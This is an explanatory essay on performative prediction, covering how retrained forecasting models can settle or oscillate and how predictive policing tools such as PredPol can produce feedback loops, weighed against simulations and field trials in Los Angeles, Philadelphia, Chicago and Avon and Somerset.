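To find an optimal model, an institution has to know something about the distribution map. It could try models one after another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an algorithm that shortens this search by using all the data each model produces, not only its error score. If the institution knows ε, it can work out limits on the error of models it has never used and rule some of them out.

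The other approach is to assume a formula for the map and estimate its parts. Miller and colleagues, for example, study maps in which changing the model shifts every data point by an amount proportional to the change. The formula will usually be somewhat wrong, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that it can still work better than trial and error when data are scarce. Halving the statistical error takes about four times as much data with a formula, but could take about 2,000 times as much with the general search if the model has ten parameters.

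Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a method for finding the stable forecast from only three successive forecasts when outcomes depend on the forecast in a straight line, as they do at the border. Suppose the forecasts are 50, 40 and 52. The first change is −10 and the second is +12, so the factor is 12/−10, or −1.2. The agency can then work out that 100 people would arrive if the forecast were zero, and that the stable forecast is 100/2.2, or 45.5. It can adopt that forecast directly, whereas further retraining would have taken it further away. The figure of 100 may be even more useful, because it estimates arrivals without any guards, but only if the straight line holds down to a forecast of zero.

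Hardt warns that the method fails if the world is also changing for other reasons. Suppose the factor is −0.5, and the first two forecasts are 50 and 75. A drought then raises the number who would come to an unguarded crossing from 100 to 120, so the third forecast is 82.5 instead of 62.5. The forecast has risen by 25 and then by 7.5, and dividing the second change by the first gives a factor of +0.3. The agency would wrongly conclude that its forecasts attract migrants rather than deter them.

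Hardt also shows that analysts can stabilize forecasts under strong feedback with *regularization*, a penalty on large predictions, which they normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. With a factor of −1.2 and a penalty as heavy as the squared error itself, the border forecasts settle at 31.25, but 62.5 people then arrive, twice as many as forecast. Hardt argues that the penalty preserves the ranking of places even when it distorts the numbers, and analysts who know the factor can recover the undistorted stable forecast.

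An agency that has to order beds needs the numbers as well as the ranking. The ranking is also reliable only if every place reacts equally strongly to its forecast. Suppose arrivals at one crossing equal 100 − 0.5 × forecast, and arrivals at another equal 90 − 0.2 × forecast. The stable forecasts are 66.7 and 75, so the second crossing ranks higher, although more people would come to the first if neither had guards.

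### Worlds with memory

So far, the data have depended only on the model now in use. In practice, people take time to react, and earlier models still affect the data. Loan applicants, for instance, can improve their finances only a little at a time. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) therefore let the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data. A model is then stable when the data have stopped changing under it and it is the best fit to those data. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining reaches such a point under a limit on sensitivity similar to the earlier one.

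Retraining can be steadier when people adjust to forecasts gradually. Suppose the factor at the border is −1.2, but people make only half of their adjustment to a new forecast each month. If the agency retrains monthly, starting from 50, its forecasts go to 45, then 45.5, and stay there. If it waits for people to finish adjusting before it retrains, its forecasts again swing more widely each time.

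Memory also makes models harder to judge. An agency that checks its new model after a month will see a mixture of reactions to that model and the previous one. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic might settle within hours of a change to a navigation app, while borrowers could take years to learn how a bank's model works.

### Changing the world and learning from it

An institution often tests a model on a small group before using it on everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what the institution can learn from this test when the small group, the wider population or both react to the predictions. They prove upper limits on how much worse the model could do on the population than on the test group.

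The limits grow with the share of people in the test group whose data change after the predictions. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case, the test group makes the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. For example, drivers in San Francisco might trust a new routing app and behave as it predicts, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the reverse, so the company would see excellent results until the full launch.

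Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the limits with German employment records. Job centres in many countries predict who is likely to stay unemployed and offer those people training, which should make the prediction less likely to come true. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had some change in their records within 14 days. In one calculation, they treated these changes as reactions to a model and found, with 95% confidence, that the model's error on the whole population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.30. Of that 0.30, 0.29 comes from the 3% whose records changed and 0.01 from the usual uncertainty of sampling.

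That guarantee is weak. The error is measured as log loss, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.69. If the model's error on the sample were 0.4, its error on the population could be as high as 0.7 under the guarantee, which is no better than always answering 50%.

In a second calculation, with 41,585 people, they simulated a job centre that trains between 1% and 50% of them, starting with those at highest predicted risk. They assumed that training always leads to a job. The limit on the model's error rose as the centre trained more people.

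Rodemann and colleagues call both calculations illustrations, because a real application would need records of past predictions, which are rarely available. Neither calculation measures performativity. Many of the 1,816 people's records would probably have changed without any model, since people who lose a job often find another or move. A rising upper limit on the error also doesn't prove that the error itself rises. The results do support the narrower conclusion that the more people a job centre helps because of a model, the weaker the guarantees it can draw from its records about people it hasn't yet reached.

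The changed records are still useful because they show how many people react. Rodemann and colleagues recommend that institutions keep the first model, fitted before anyone reacted, and use the later records to estimate how strongly the wider population will respond. Keeping the first model gives the best guarantee, though not necessarily the lowest error. If a drought or a new war has changed migration since that model was fitted, an agency would be unwise to keep using it just because its guarantee is tighter.

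### How well the theory fits institutions

Convergence can take more retrainings than an institution will carry out. If each retraining multiplies the remaining error by 0.5, four retrainings remove about 94% of the starting error. If the factor is 0.9, removing 90% takes 22 retrainings, which is 22 years for a ministry that retrains annually. Governments, borders and wars will have changed by then, and the stable model will have changed as a result. The ministry's first two or three models therefore matter more than the one it would eventually reach.

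Outcomes can also be slow to appear. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and a ministry that forecasts civil war over the next three years has to wait three years to score each forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution if the institution has to rely on real data. The institution could retrain its model thousands of times on a computer if it had a good simulation of people's reactions, but it doesn't know enough about those reactions to build one.

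Retraining can become unstable when several institutions forecast the same thing. Suppose the police and the border agency each forecast arrivals and post officers, and each forecast reduces arrivals by 0.6 times its size. If only one of them used a model, its factor would be −0.6 and its forecasts would settle with retraining. When both retrain at the same time, the combined factor is −1.2 and the forecasts swing more widely each time. An agency that tested its model alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to this case and show that if every forecaster uses a no-regret algorithm, a random choice among the combinations of models they have used is stable for all of them. Two agencies that don't share their plans might struggle to make that choice together.

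The biggest gap is that nobody has recorded a full distribution map for a real institution, as far as Kehrenberg and colleagues know. An institution would have to deploy many different models and record what happened under each, which could be very expensive, and unethical if a bad model sends armed officers to the wrong people. Researchers instead add made-up reactions to artificial data, or to real data such as the credit records. These experiments can confirm that the mathematics works, but a border agency can't use them to find out whether its own factor is closer to 0.5 or 1.2.

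## Can police forecasts confirm themselves through police records?

A police forecast can appear to come true without any change in crime if officers record more offences wherever it sends them. This is hard to detect in a real city, because nobody knows how much crime goes unrecorded. Many researchers have therefore used models and simulations, in which they set the amount of crime themselves. Most of these use the algorithm published by PredPol, an American company that sold crime forecasts to police forces.

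### The aftershock model

PredPol's model comes from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely, and a burglary makes further burglaries nearby more likely for a while, for example because the burglar comes back. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, divide a city into boxes 150 metres square and estimate the rate of crime in each box n at time t as:

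λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The *background rate*, μₙ, reflects how much crime the box had over the past year. The sum adds an amount for each earlier crime in the box. Here tᵢ is the time of the crime, θ is the average number of further crimes one crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades.

Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.01 crimes per day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A new burglary adds 0.02, which triples the rate to 0.03. After a week the rate has fallen to 0.02, and after a month it is almost back to 0.01. Every morning the software recalculates the rates and puts the 20 highest boxes on a map for officers to patrol.

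The formula has no term for patrols, and Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not account for the possibility that police might interrupt a chain of crimes. If a force puts both discovered and reported incidents into the data, the formula counts them equally, although only the discovered ones depend on where the forecast sent patrols.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used PredPol's algorithm against drug crime. They chose drugs because a national health survey provides an estimate of drug use that doesn't depend on the police. Applying the survey to a computer-generated population resembling Oakland's suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But in police records, two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests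 as the rest of the city.

Lum and Isaac first ran the algorithm on the real police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. The algorithm's choices had no effect on the records in this test, so the disparity came from bias already in the records rather than from feedback.

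They then added feedback by increasing the number of crimes observed in each targeted square by 20% and including the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted squares grew wider than it had without the extra crimes. But the 20% was an assumption, and because it was always applied to the crimes police had actually recorded, no square's count could rise more than 20% above the real records.

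PredPol's defenders objected to the Oakland study on the grounds that the company did not forecast drug crime. Isaac (2018) replied in *Human in the Loop* that journalists had found emails in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict. Still, The Markup (2021), an American news organisation, points out that the study did not involve any of PredPol's actual predictions. Another objection was that people don't always use drugs at home, so a map of where users live may not show where drug crime happens. Lum and Isaac answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback result doesn't depend on that map. If patrols find extra crime, they will distort even records that were representative to begin with. That is correct, but it doesn't establish how much extra crime patrols find.

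### One officer and two districts

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out how far such a loop can go. They imagine one officer, two districts (A and B) and an urn of balls. Each ball stands for a crime record and is labelled with its district. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the district on its label, so a district with more records tends to get more visits. If she finds a crime on patrol, she adds another ball with that district's label.

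Suppose that all records come from the officer, who finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, so A should get 10/21 of them, or 47.6%. Let x be A's share of the balls. On an average day, A gains 0.10x balls and B gains 0.11(1 − x), so A's share of the new balls is:

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

When x is 50%, A's share of the new balls is 47.6%, which is correct. But adding these balls lowers x, so the officer visits A less often and finds less crime there. By the time x reaches 47.6%, A's share of the new balls has fallen to 45.2%. This share is always lower than x, so x keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all patrols go to B.

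If both districts have the same crime rate, x settles at a random value that depends on the starting records and on early luck. An officer who starts with one ball for each district is as likely to end up spending 5% of her time in A as 50% or 95%, so she would never learn that the crime rates are the same.

The loop can be very slow, though. Suppose a force starts with five years of records, split evenly between A and B. The total number of records would have to grow about 72-fold before A's share fell from 50% to 40%, which would take more than 350 years. If the force used only the past year's records, as in PredPol's trials, the same fall would take about two years. Discarding old data helps a model keep up with a changing city, but it also speeds up the loop.

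If the runaway loop sends every patrol to B, A has no police despite having nearly as much crime. The force also stops learning about A, and would be slow to notice if crime there doubled. Officers do find slightly more crime this way. An officer who always goes to B finds a crime on 11% of days, compared with 10.5% if her patrols are proportional to crime.

### Adding reports from the public

Residents report crimes whether or not the officer is in their district, and these reports limit the loop. Suppose they too arrive at rates of 10% in A and 11% in B. Let w be the weight the model gives to discovered incidents, and 1 − w the weight it gives to reported ones. A's share of patrols settles where it equals A's share of new records:

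x = [0.10(1 − w) + 0.10wx] / [0.21(1 − w) + w(0.11 − 0.01x)]

If the two kinds of record weigh equally, x is 46.4%, close to the correct 47.6%. If discovered incidents have a weight of 0.9, x is 37.6%. The same calculation for districts with crime rates of 10% and 20% gives larger errors:

| Weight of discovered incidents | A's share of patrols, rates 10% and 11% | A's share of patrols, rates 10% and 20% |
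|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct share) | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 46.4% | 26.8% |
| 0.9 | 37.6% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The loop therefore does little harm when the weights are equal and the districts are similar. But as Ensign and colleagues point out, forecasts are most useful to police when districts differ.

### Correcting for where officers went

Ensign and colleagues also found a way to stop the loop. If the officer spends 90% of her days in A, she will naturally discover more crime there, so the force should discard 90% of the incidents she discovers in A and 10% of those she discovers in B. In general, the chance of keeping an incident from A is 1 − x, and the chance of keeping one from B is x. On an average day, the number of new balls is then:

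- for A: x × 0.10 × (1 − x)
- for B: (1 − x) × 0.11 × x

The factor x(1 − x) appears in both lines, so the new balls are in the ratio 10 to 11 however the officer divides her time. A force could get the same result without discarding data by giving less weight to incidents discovered on likelier visits, as survey designers do when some people are more likely to be sampled than others. Reported incidents don't need this filter, because they don't depend on the patrols.

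Ensign and colleagues tested this with the Oakland drug data. One test compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Patrols proportional to estimated drug use would have sent 56.7% of officers to the first area. With only discovered incidents, the urn model ended up sending every officer there. PredPol's own algorithm, retrained daily for a simulated year, gave shares that varied wildly from run to run and didn't settle on the correct one. With the filter, both models stayed close to the correct share, though PredPol's forecasts were still noisy.

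The filter works only if every area has some chance of a visit. In these tests, a weighted coin toss decided where the officer went, whereas PredPol's software lists the top 20 boxes. The filter discards everything officers discover in a box they always visit, and it has nothing to keep from a box they never visit. A force that wanted to use the filter would have to choose some patrol locations partly by chance and record how likely each visit was.

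### When victims' reports mislead

PredPol said it left arrests, drug offences and traffic stops out of its data, which would remove many of the incidents that police discover themselves. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested whether a model that uses only victims' reports would be safe. They simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, using a survey of about 10,000 residents to set how much crime each district had and what share of it victims reported. That share ranged from 13% to 33% across districts.

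Each day the model chose 50 hot spots from a grid of squares one kilometre wide. When it had data on all crimes, it gave each district about the right number of hot spots. With only reported crimes, it gave Usaquén, where victims reported 13% of crimes, about a fifth of the correct number, and Kennedy, where they reported 28%, about a quarter too many. On average, a square had to have 2.7 times as much crime to become a hot spot in one low-reporting district as in Kennedy.

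Akpinar and colleagues found that dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate, an obvious remedy for underreporting, mostly corrected the number of hot spots in each district but often put them in the wrong squares. The adjustment raises the forecast for every square in a district by the same factor, so it can't recover which squares the unreported crimes were in.

The model gave too few patrols to Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, so its errors did not simply favour the rich. There was also no feedback, because patrols had no effect on crime or reporting. The Bogotá result is therefore evidence that a model can be wrong from the start, but not that it gets worse with use.

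*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) added feedback to a similar simulation by making police more likely to learn of crimes in and around the hot spots. Its measure of unequal policing between districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5% on average. The share of crimes that police learned of outside the hot spots explained 69% of the variation between simulations, more than any other factor, while the share inside explained about 5%. That suggests a force could weaken the loop by getting better information about neglected areas, even if it kept patrolling the hot spots. But *FairSense* assumed a very large gap in what police learn, with 80% to 100% of crimes known in hot spots and 20% to 50% elsewhere.

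### Hot spots from random data

Forecasts can confirm themselves even when the model starts with unbiased records. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues tested this in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* (2022). They scattered simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares, so that no square was more dangerous than another. Police recorded a baseline of about 30% of crimes in every square, and a larger share where the forecast was high. By day 48, the squares had split into a heavily policed group and a neglected one. A few squares had more crime early on by chance. This drew patrols, the patrols recorded more of the crime there, and the extra records drew more patrols.

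Chapman and colleagues blame the choice of model, arguing that a model that assumes crime leads to more crime nearby will produce hot spots even where there are none. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, object that limited patrols could explain the result just as well. If police can cover only ten areas, those areas will stand out in the records even if the model ranks all areas equally.

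The objection doesn't quite fit the experiment as Chapman and colleagues describe it, because recording rose gradually with the forecast instead of only in ten places. But the rule compared each square with the average, so a square that was relatively far above the others by chance could get the largest boost even if the absolute difference was small. That would concentrate patrols under almost any model.

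Chapman and colleagues' other tests also point to the records rather than the model as the cause. When they removed the extra police records, the same algorithm usually classified the crimes as random. When patrols added little to what police would have recorded anyway, the squares did not split. A final test, using data resembling crime in the English county of Kent, had too few crimes to be conclusive. Ensign and colleagues' urn model contains no theory of crime, but it can also produce very unequal patrols in two equal districts.

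### Is older hot spot mapping any better?

Police forces concentrated patrols in high-crime areas long before they had PredPol, so a fair test of the algorithm should compare it with what they would otherwise do. Semsar and colleagues did this for Baltimore, using real crime records and simulating 300 days from January 2019. They compared PredPol with hot spot mapping, which marks where recorded crimes are densest, using either the past month's records or at least a year's. Each method decided where to send officers, and the crimes those officers detected were added to its data. The simulations covered eight scenarios, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), whether the new data also included reports from the public, and whether they used all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

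Hot spot mapping had feedback problems too. Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the most crime in seven of the eight scenarios and had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods' average share of officers in five. But inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew in all eight scenarios under PredPol, six under the one-month map and three under the long-term map, and in most scenarios it grew fastest under PredPol. By the last day, the long-term map was detecting the most crime in six scenarios.

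Oakland's pattern does not always hold, because the direction of the bias depended on which crimes were in PredPol's data. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the data covered only aggravated assaults, and towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios when the data covered all crimes. Even then, Black neighbourhoods had more police on average in most simulations.

The 300-day simulation is limited evidence for a city deciding whether to use PredPol for a one-year trial and the long-term map permanently. Semsar and colleagues did not run it for longer because changes in the real crime pattern would have become hard to separate from feedback. In the urn, bias grows steadily, but in their simulation it sometimes shrank when reported crime shifted to a new area, and could then grow again there.

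### What the simulations assume

All the simulations with feedback assume that officers record noticeably more crime where they patrol. In the Baltimore simulation, a single officer has a 50% chance of detecting each crime in the neighbourhood, and four officers detect 94% of them. Real patrols probably detect far less. Akpinar and colleagues mention a field trial in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 hot spot patrols led to four arrests, though officers can record crimes without arresting anyone. The effect must also vary by offence. Patrols discover many drug deals that nobody would have reported, but they rarely see a burglary in progress. But officers who know they are in a predicted hot spot may look harder for offences, which would strengthen the feedback loop.

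The Oakland, Bogotá and Baltimore simulations also leave out deterrence, which is the main reason for sending patrols. Suppose residents of a street report ten burglaries a month without patrols and six with them. If the officers also record one drug offence, the street has seven records instead of ten. Its forecast falls, and the patrols may leave even though they were reducing burglary. If the officers record five drug offences, the street has eleven records, and its forecast rises even though there are fewer burglaries. The records confirm the forecast only if patrols add more records than they prevent. The simulations cannot show whether this happens in a real city, because they assume that patrols deter no crime.

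They also assume that police always go where the algorithm sends them and that the algorithm gets the new records every day. Daily updating is realistic for PredPol, but perfect compliance is less realistic. Officers who answer emergency calls or ignore the map would collect records elsewhere, which would weaken the feedback loop.

Some newer work drops the assumption of fixed reporting rates. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) simulates crime policy in Bolivia. In the simulation, patrols can push crime into neighbouring places, and victims report more when they trust the police. Crimes and reports are counted separately, so a rise in reports isn't mistaken for a rise in crime. A real police force can't observe the number of crimes directly. It could estimate it by surveying victims, but even Bogotá's large survey was too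 coarse to correct forecasts for individual squares.

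## Do forecast-led patrols and watchlists reduce the crime they predict?

Most simulations of police feedback assume that patrols deter nobody. Field trials can test this by randomly varying which forecast officers follow, or how they respond to it, and counting later crimes. Few police forces have allowed such trials, and the best-known one is weaker evidence than it appears from its headline result.

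### Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and colleagues tested PredPol's algorithm in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. For each shift, the algorithm and a police analyst separately selected 20 boxes on a map as likely locations for burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. A random draw decided which map officers got that day. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. Officers patrolled the boxes when they had time and chose their own tactics.

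The researchers measured accuracy using maps that officers never saw. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of the target crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%. In Kent, England, the algorithm's boxes contained 9.8% in Maidstone and 6.8% in Sevenoaks, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst's. Kent police did not patrol these boxes during the test, so the Kent results do not show whether forecasts reduce crime.

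Mohler and colleagues calculated that patrols using the algorithm's map cut crime in Los Angeles by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes a week in each division. They compared each day's crime count with the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On days with the algorithm's map, every extra 1,000 minutes went with about one fewer crime. On days with an analyst's map, the drop was about half as large and could easily have been chance. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, misreports the result as a 7.4% drop per thousand minutes relative to the analysts' patrols. The 7.4% is the calculated drop from an average amount of patrolling compared with none.

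The random draw determined which map officers got, but not how long they spent in the boxes. They patrolled the boxes when they weren't answering calls, so they probably had more time to patrol on quiet days. Days with more patrolling would then have less crime even if the patrols deterred nobody.

The estimated effect is also suspiciously large. Officers in Southwest had the algorithm's map for 117 days, so 4.3 fewer crimes a week would mean about 70 fewer in total. But on the 117 days when they had the analyst's map, only 46 crimes happened in the boxes the algorithm had picked. To prevent 70, patrols would have had to deter many crimes outside the boxes. This is possible, because an offender who sees a police car may give up for the evening, but a simpler explanation seems to be that officers had more time to patrol on quiet days.

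The map used each day was drawn at random, so the proper comparison is between whole days, and it shows almost no difference. Foothill had 5.6 target crimes a day with either map, and Southwest had 8.4. North Hollywood had 8.7 with the algorithm's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. The algorithm may still have been somewhat better, because chance could hide a difference of several per cent. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, accept that the data are too imprecise to show that it reduced crime more than the analysts did.

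Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and three more of the trial's seven authors sat on its board of advisers. They disclosed these ties in the paper. The ties are a good reason for independent researchers to repeat the trial, though they don't make the counts wrong.

If patrols deter crime, a forecast should look less accurate once police act on it, and the trial also offers a rare measurement of this possible effect. In Southwest, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of target crimes when officers had the other map, but 3.9% when officers had the algorithm's map and could patrol those boxes. These percentages represent only 46 and 38 crimes, so the difference could be chance.

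### Arrests in the predicted boxes

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to test whether the algorithm led police to arrest a larger share of Black or Latino people. They found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between days with the algorithm's map and days with the analysts'. Total arrests in each division were also similar. Inside the boxes, though, arrests adjusted for the number of days were roughly twice as high with the algorithm's map as with the analysts', at 61 versus 33 in Foothill, 57 versus 34 in North Hollywood and 208 versus 102 in Southwest.

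The algorithm's boxes also had more crime. In two divisions, arrests per reported crime were about the same with either map, and in Foothill they were lower with the algorithm's map (8.5% compared with 14.9%). The doubling is therefore weak evidence that being in a predicted box made officers quicker to arrest people.

The study can't show whether the arrests were fair. If officers already arrested Black residents too often, an algorithm that left this bias unchanged would pass the test. Similar ethnic shares can also hide a large local change. Arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158 in Southwest's boxes, although they fell slightly across the division as a whole. Residents of those boxes might reasonably care more about the local increase.

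Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to forecasts like those they tested, which used reported burglaries and car crime. They say pessimism may be warranted if a force instead used arrests, or offences that officers have more discretion over. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the Oakland simulation, which used drug arrests.

### The same forecast, used in three ways

In 2012 the research organisation RAND evaluated a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana. Some police districts got forecasts of property crime and others got conventional crime maps, and both groups ran special operations in the places their maps marked. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a review by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, reports that RAND found no meaningful drop in property crime from using the forecasts. RAND's researchers could not tell whether the result was because the trial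 was too small, the districts had not carried out the programme properly, or the idea itself was wrong.

Less rigorous comparisons have produced more favorable results. According to the R Street Institute, crime fell by 8% and 9% in the two zones of Atlanta where police piloted PredPol in 2013, while it rose elsewhere, and the force then adopted the software citywide. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in those zones.

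In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested different ways for police to use forecasts from the same software. They randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. In the first group, officers heard about the predicted areas at roll-call and paid attention to them when they could. The second group also had a marked car that patrolled only those areas, and the third had an unmarked car instead, often with officers in plain clothes. The fourth group had no access to the forecasts and policed as usual.

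The software, HunchLab, picked three blocks in each district for an eight-hour shift each day. The trial covered property crime for three months in the summer of 2015 and violent crime for three months the following winter, after the researchers had reassigned the districts at random. Because officers had to drive through neighbouring streets to circle a block, the researchers counted crime in the surrounding blocks too. The results below are relative to districts without forecasts:

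| What police did with the forecast | Property crime | 95% range for property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told officers at roll-call | +11% | −57% to +175% | +56% |
| Also sent an unmarked car | +13% | −57% to +184% | +4% |
| Also sent a marked car | −31% | −73% to +78% | +24% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, because there were too few crimes. Over three months of shifts, the five districts without forecasts had only 68 property crimes and 24 violent crimes in the areas the software picked. If the marked-car districts would otherwise have had the same 68 property crimes, a 31% fall would mean about 21 fewer. With five cars on eight-hour shifts for 90 days, that would be roughly 170 car-hours per crime prevented.

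The experiment also put the software at a disadvantage. It had to pick three blocks in every district, even where it predicted hardly any crime, and it varied its choices slightly because officers in another city had complained of boredom. The areas it picked still contained 14% of property crime in about 7% of the land, twice the share expected by chance.

CrimeSolutions rates the Philadelphia programme "Ineffective", but misreports the results. It reports a statistically significant 46% fall in property crime with marked cars, and significant rises in violent crime with two of the tactics. Ratcliffe and colleagues estimated the 46% fall for the eight hours after the cars' shift had ended, and they call the rises in violent crime non-significant. CrimeSolutions rates the Los Angeles programme "Promising", but the two trials tested different things, so they don't support concluding from these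 ratings that PredPol works and HunchLab doesn't.

The Philadelphia trial's statistics are weak, but it shows that we can't judge whether a forecast reduces crime without asking what police will do with it. The same software could cut burglary if a marked car patrols the areas on its map, but do nothing if a sergeant only reads out the map at roll-call. In the terms of the 1954 theorem, each tactic gives the forecast a different response function. A force that switched from marked to unmarked cars could therefore make an accurate forecast inaccurate without changing the software.

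However, we can't tell from the Philadelphia trial whether the forecast was necessary. The comparison districts had neither forecasts nor a dedicated car, so a marked car sent to places chosen by an experienced sergeant might have done as well. In Los Angeles, the forecast varied while the instructions to officers stayed the same. To separate the effect of the forecast from that of the dedicated car, a police force would need a trial with four groups: forecasts with and without dedicated cars, and ordinary maps with and without them.

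Supporters of forecast-led patrols can draw on the much larger body of research on hot spots. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a review in which 80% of police interventions at crime hot spots achieved noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. Mohler and colleagues describe an earlier Philadelphia experiment in which officers patrolled hot spots on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week. Those areas had 23% less crime than similar ones. The experiment ranked places by their crime over the previous three years, which requires no sophisticated software. Concentrating patrols can clearly reduce crime, but how much a daily forecast adds is much less certain.

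### Lists of people

Some police forces have forecast who will be involved in crime rather than where it will happen. In 2013, Chicago police piloted the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people whom an algorithm rated at highest risk of gun violence, partly because police had arrested them alongside people who were later killed. The department gave the names to local commanders, who were supposed to intervene before anyone got hurt.

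RAND's Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood evaluated the pilot in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). They found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and her colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find leads in unsolved shootings.

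If so, the list failed as a warning but produced records that seemed to confirm it. The people on it might also have committed more shootings than the comparison group, because matching people on their records can miss differences that police know about. Either way, the list did not protect the people on it, as it was meant to. Chicago later extended the scores to nearly 400,000 people and based them partly on arrests for violent and gun offences, so an arrest caused by the list could have raised a person's next score. Chicago dropped the programme in 2019.

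The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, scored people on their criminal histories, including arrests that led to no conviction, and analysts used the scores to choose whom deputies should visit. A 2020 *Tampa Bay Times* investigation by Kathleen McGrory and Neil Bedi found that the office had listed nearly 1,000 people over five years, at least one in ten of them under 18. Deputies went to their homes repeatedly, without a warrant or evidence of a particular crime, and fined some families for things like overgrown grass. A former deputy said the instruction was to make people's lives miserable until they moved or sued.

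The sheriff's office credited the programme with a fall in property crime. But McGrory and Bedi found that nearby jurisdictions had similar falls, and that violent crime had risen only in Pasco. This comparison is weaker evidence than a trial, but it shows no sign of a large benefit. The visits could also raise scores, since a deputy who keeps visiting a teenager has many chances to find a reason to arrest him. In 2024 the office admitted in a legal settlement that it had violated residents' constitutional rights.

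### Forecasts that hardly anyone acted on

A forecast that police ignore is useful to researchers because its errors can't be the result of successful prevention. Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought PredPol's software but barely used it. The Markup examined 23,760 of the software's predictions for 2018 and found that officers had visited only 129 of the predicted locations. Of the other 23,631 predictions, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%.

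A low success rate is normal when each forecast covers a small box and a single shift. In the favourable test in Southwest Los Angeles, the algorithm marked about 4,700 boxes, and 46 crimes happened in them, a rate of about 1%. The same number of randomly chosen boxes would have contained only about ten crimes. To judge the Plainfield forecasts fairly, an analyst would need to know how often random boxes, or boxes from an ordinary crime map, would have matched a crime. But the Plainfield figures do show that an officer sent to a predicted box would almost never have found the predicted crime there, so any benefit would have had to come from deterrence.

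Avon and Somerset Police, in the west of England, built a much larger set of forecasts. In June 2026, Wilding and Burgess reported on at least 23 models, including ones that predicted who would commit burglary, go missing or become a victim of domestic abuse (*Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*). One app was designed to hold data on about 300,000 people. WIRED and Liberty Investigates carried out the investigation jointly, and Liberty Investigates' parent organisation supports a legal challenge to the app.

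Two of the models scored children in Bristol for their risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. At first they used council data such as school absences and rent arrears. Gary Davies, who ran the project for the council, recalls that most of the children with the highest scores were already known to social workers. Police later stopped using the council's data because they wanted to use the models across a wider area and couldn't get similar data from other councils. Staff then noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable were no longer on the lists, and some stopped checking the names. The council had stopped using both models by 2023.

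Davies says his staff never relied on the scores, so any effect on families would have been minimal. Debbie Watson, a Bristol professor who has studied the project, believes the scores seriously affected some young people. Neither the council nor the police kept records of the decision to drop the models, which makes it hard to tell who is right.

The investigation also obtained more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 of the force's models and had Eticas, an AI auditing firm, review them. For over three years, fewer than one in ten of the people a burglary model flagged went on to offend. A rate of 10% would still be far above the average resident's chance of committing a burglary, so the model may have had some predictive value. The force says it never used this model in practice.

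The force does use the model in its offender app. In the latest audit data, from July 2025, it identified only one in three of the people who offended, and one in four of the people it flagged did not offend. These figures are ambiguous because police may have acted on the scores. If an officer's visit persuaded a flagged person to stop offending, the audit would count a successful intervention as a false alarm. If officers watched flagged people more closely and so caught more of them, the audit would count the extra arrests as correct predictions. The force can't tell how much either happened without a record of whom officers visited and why.

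### Where police use forecasts now

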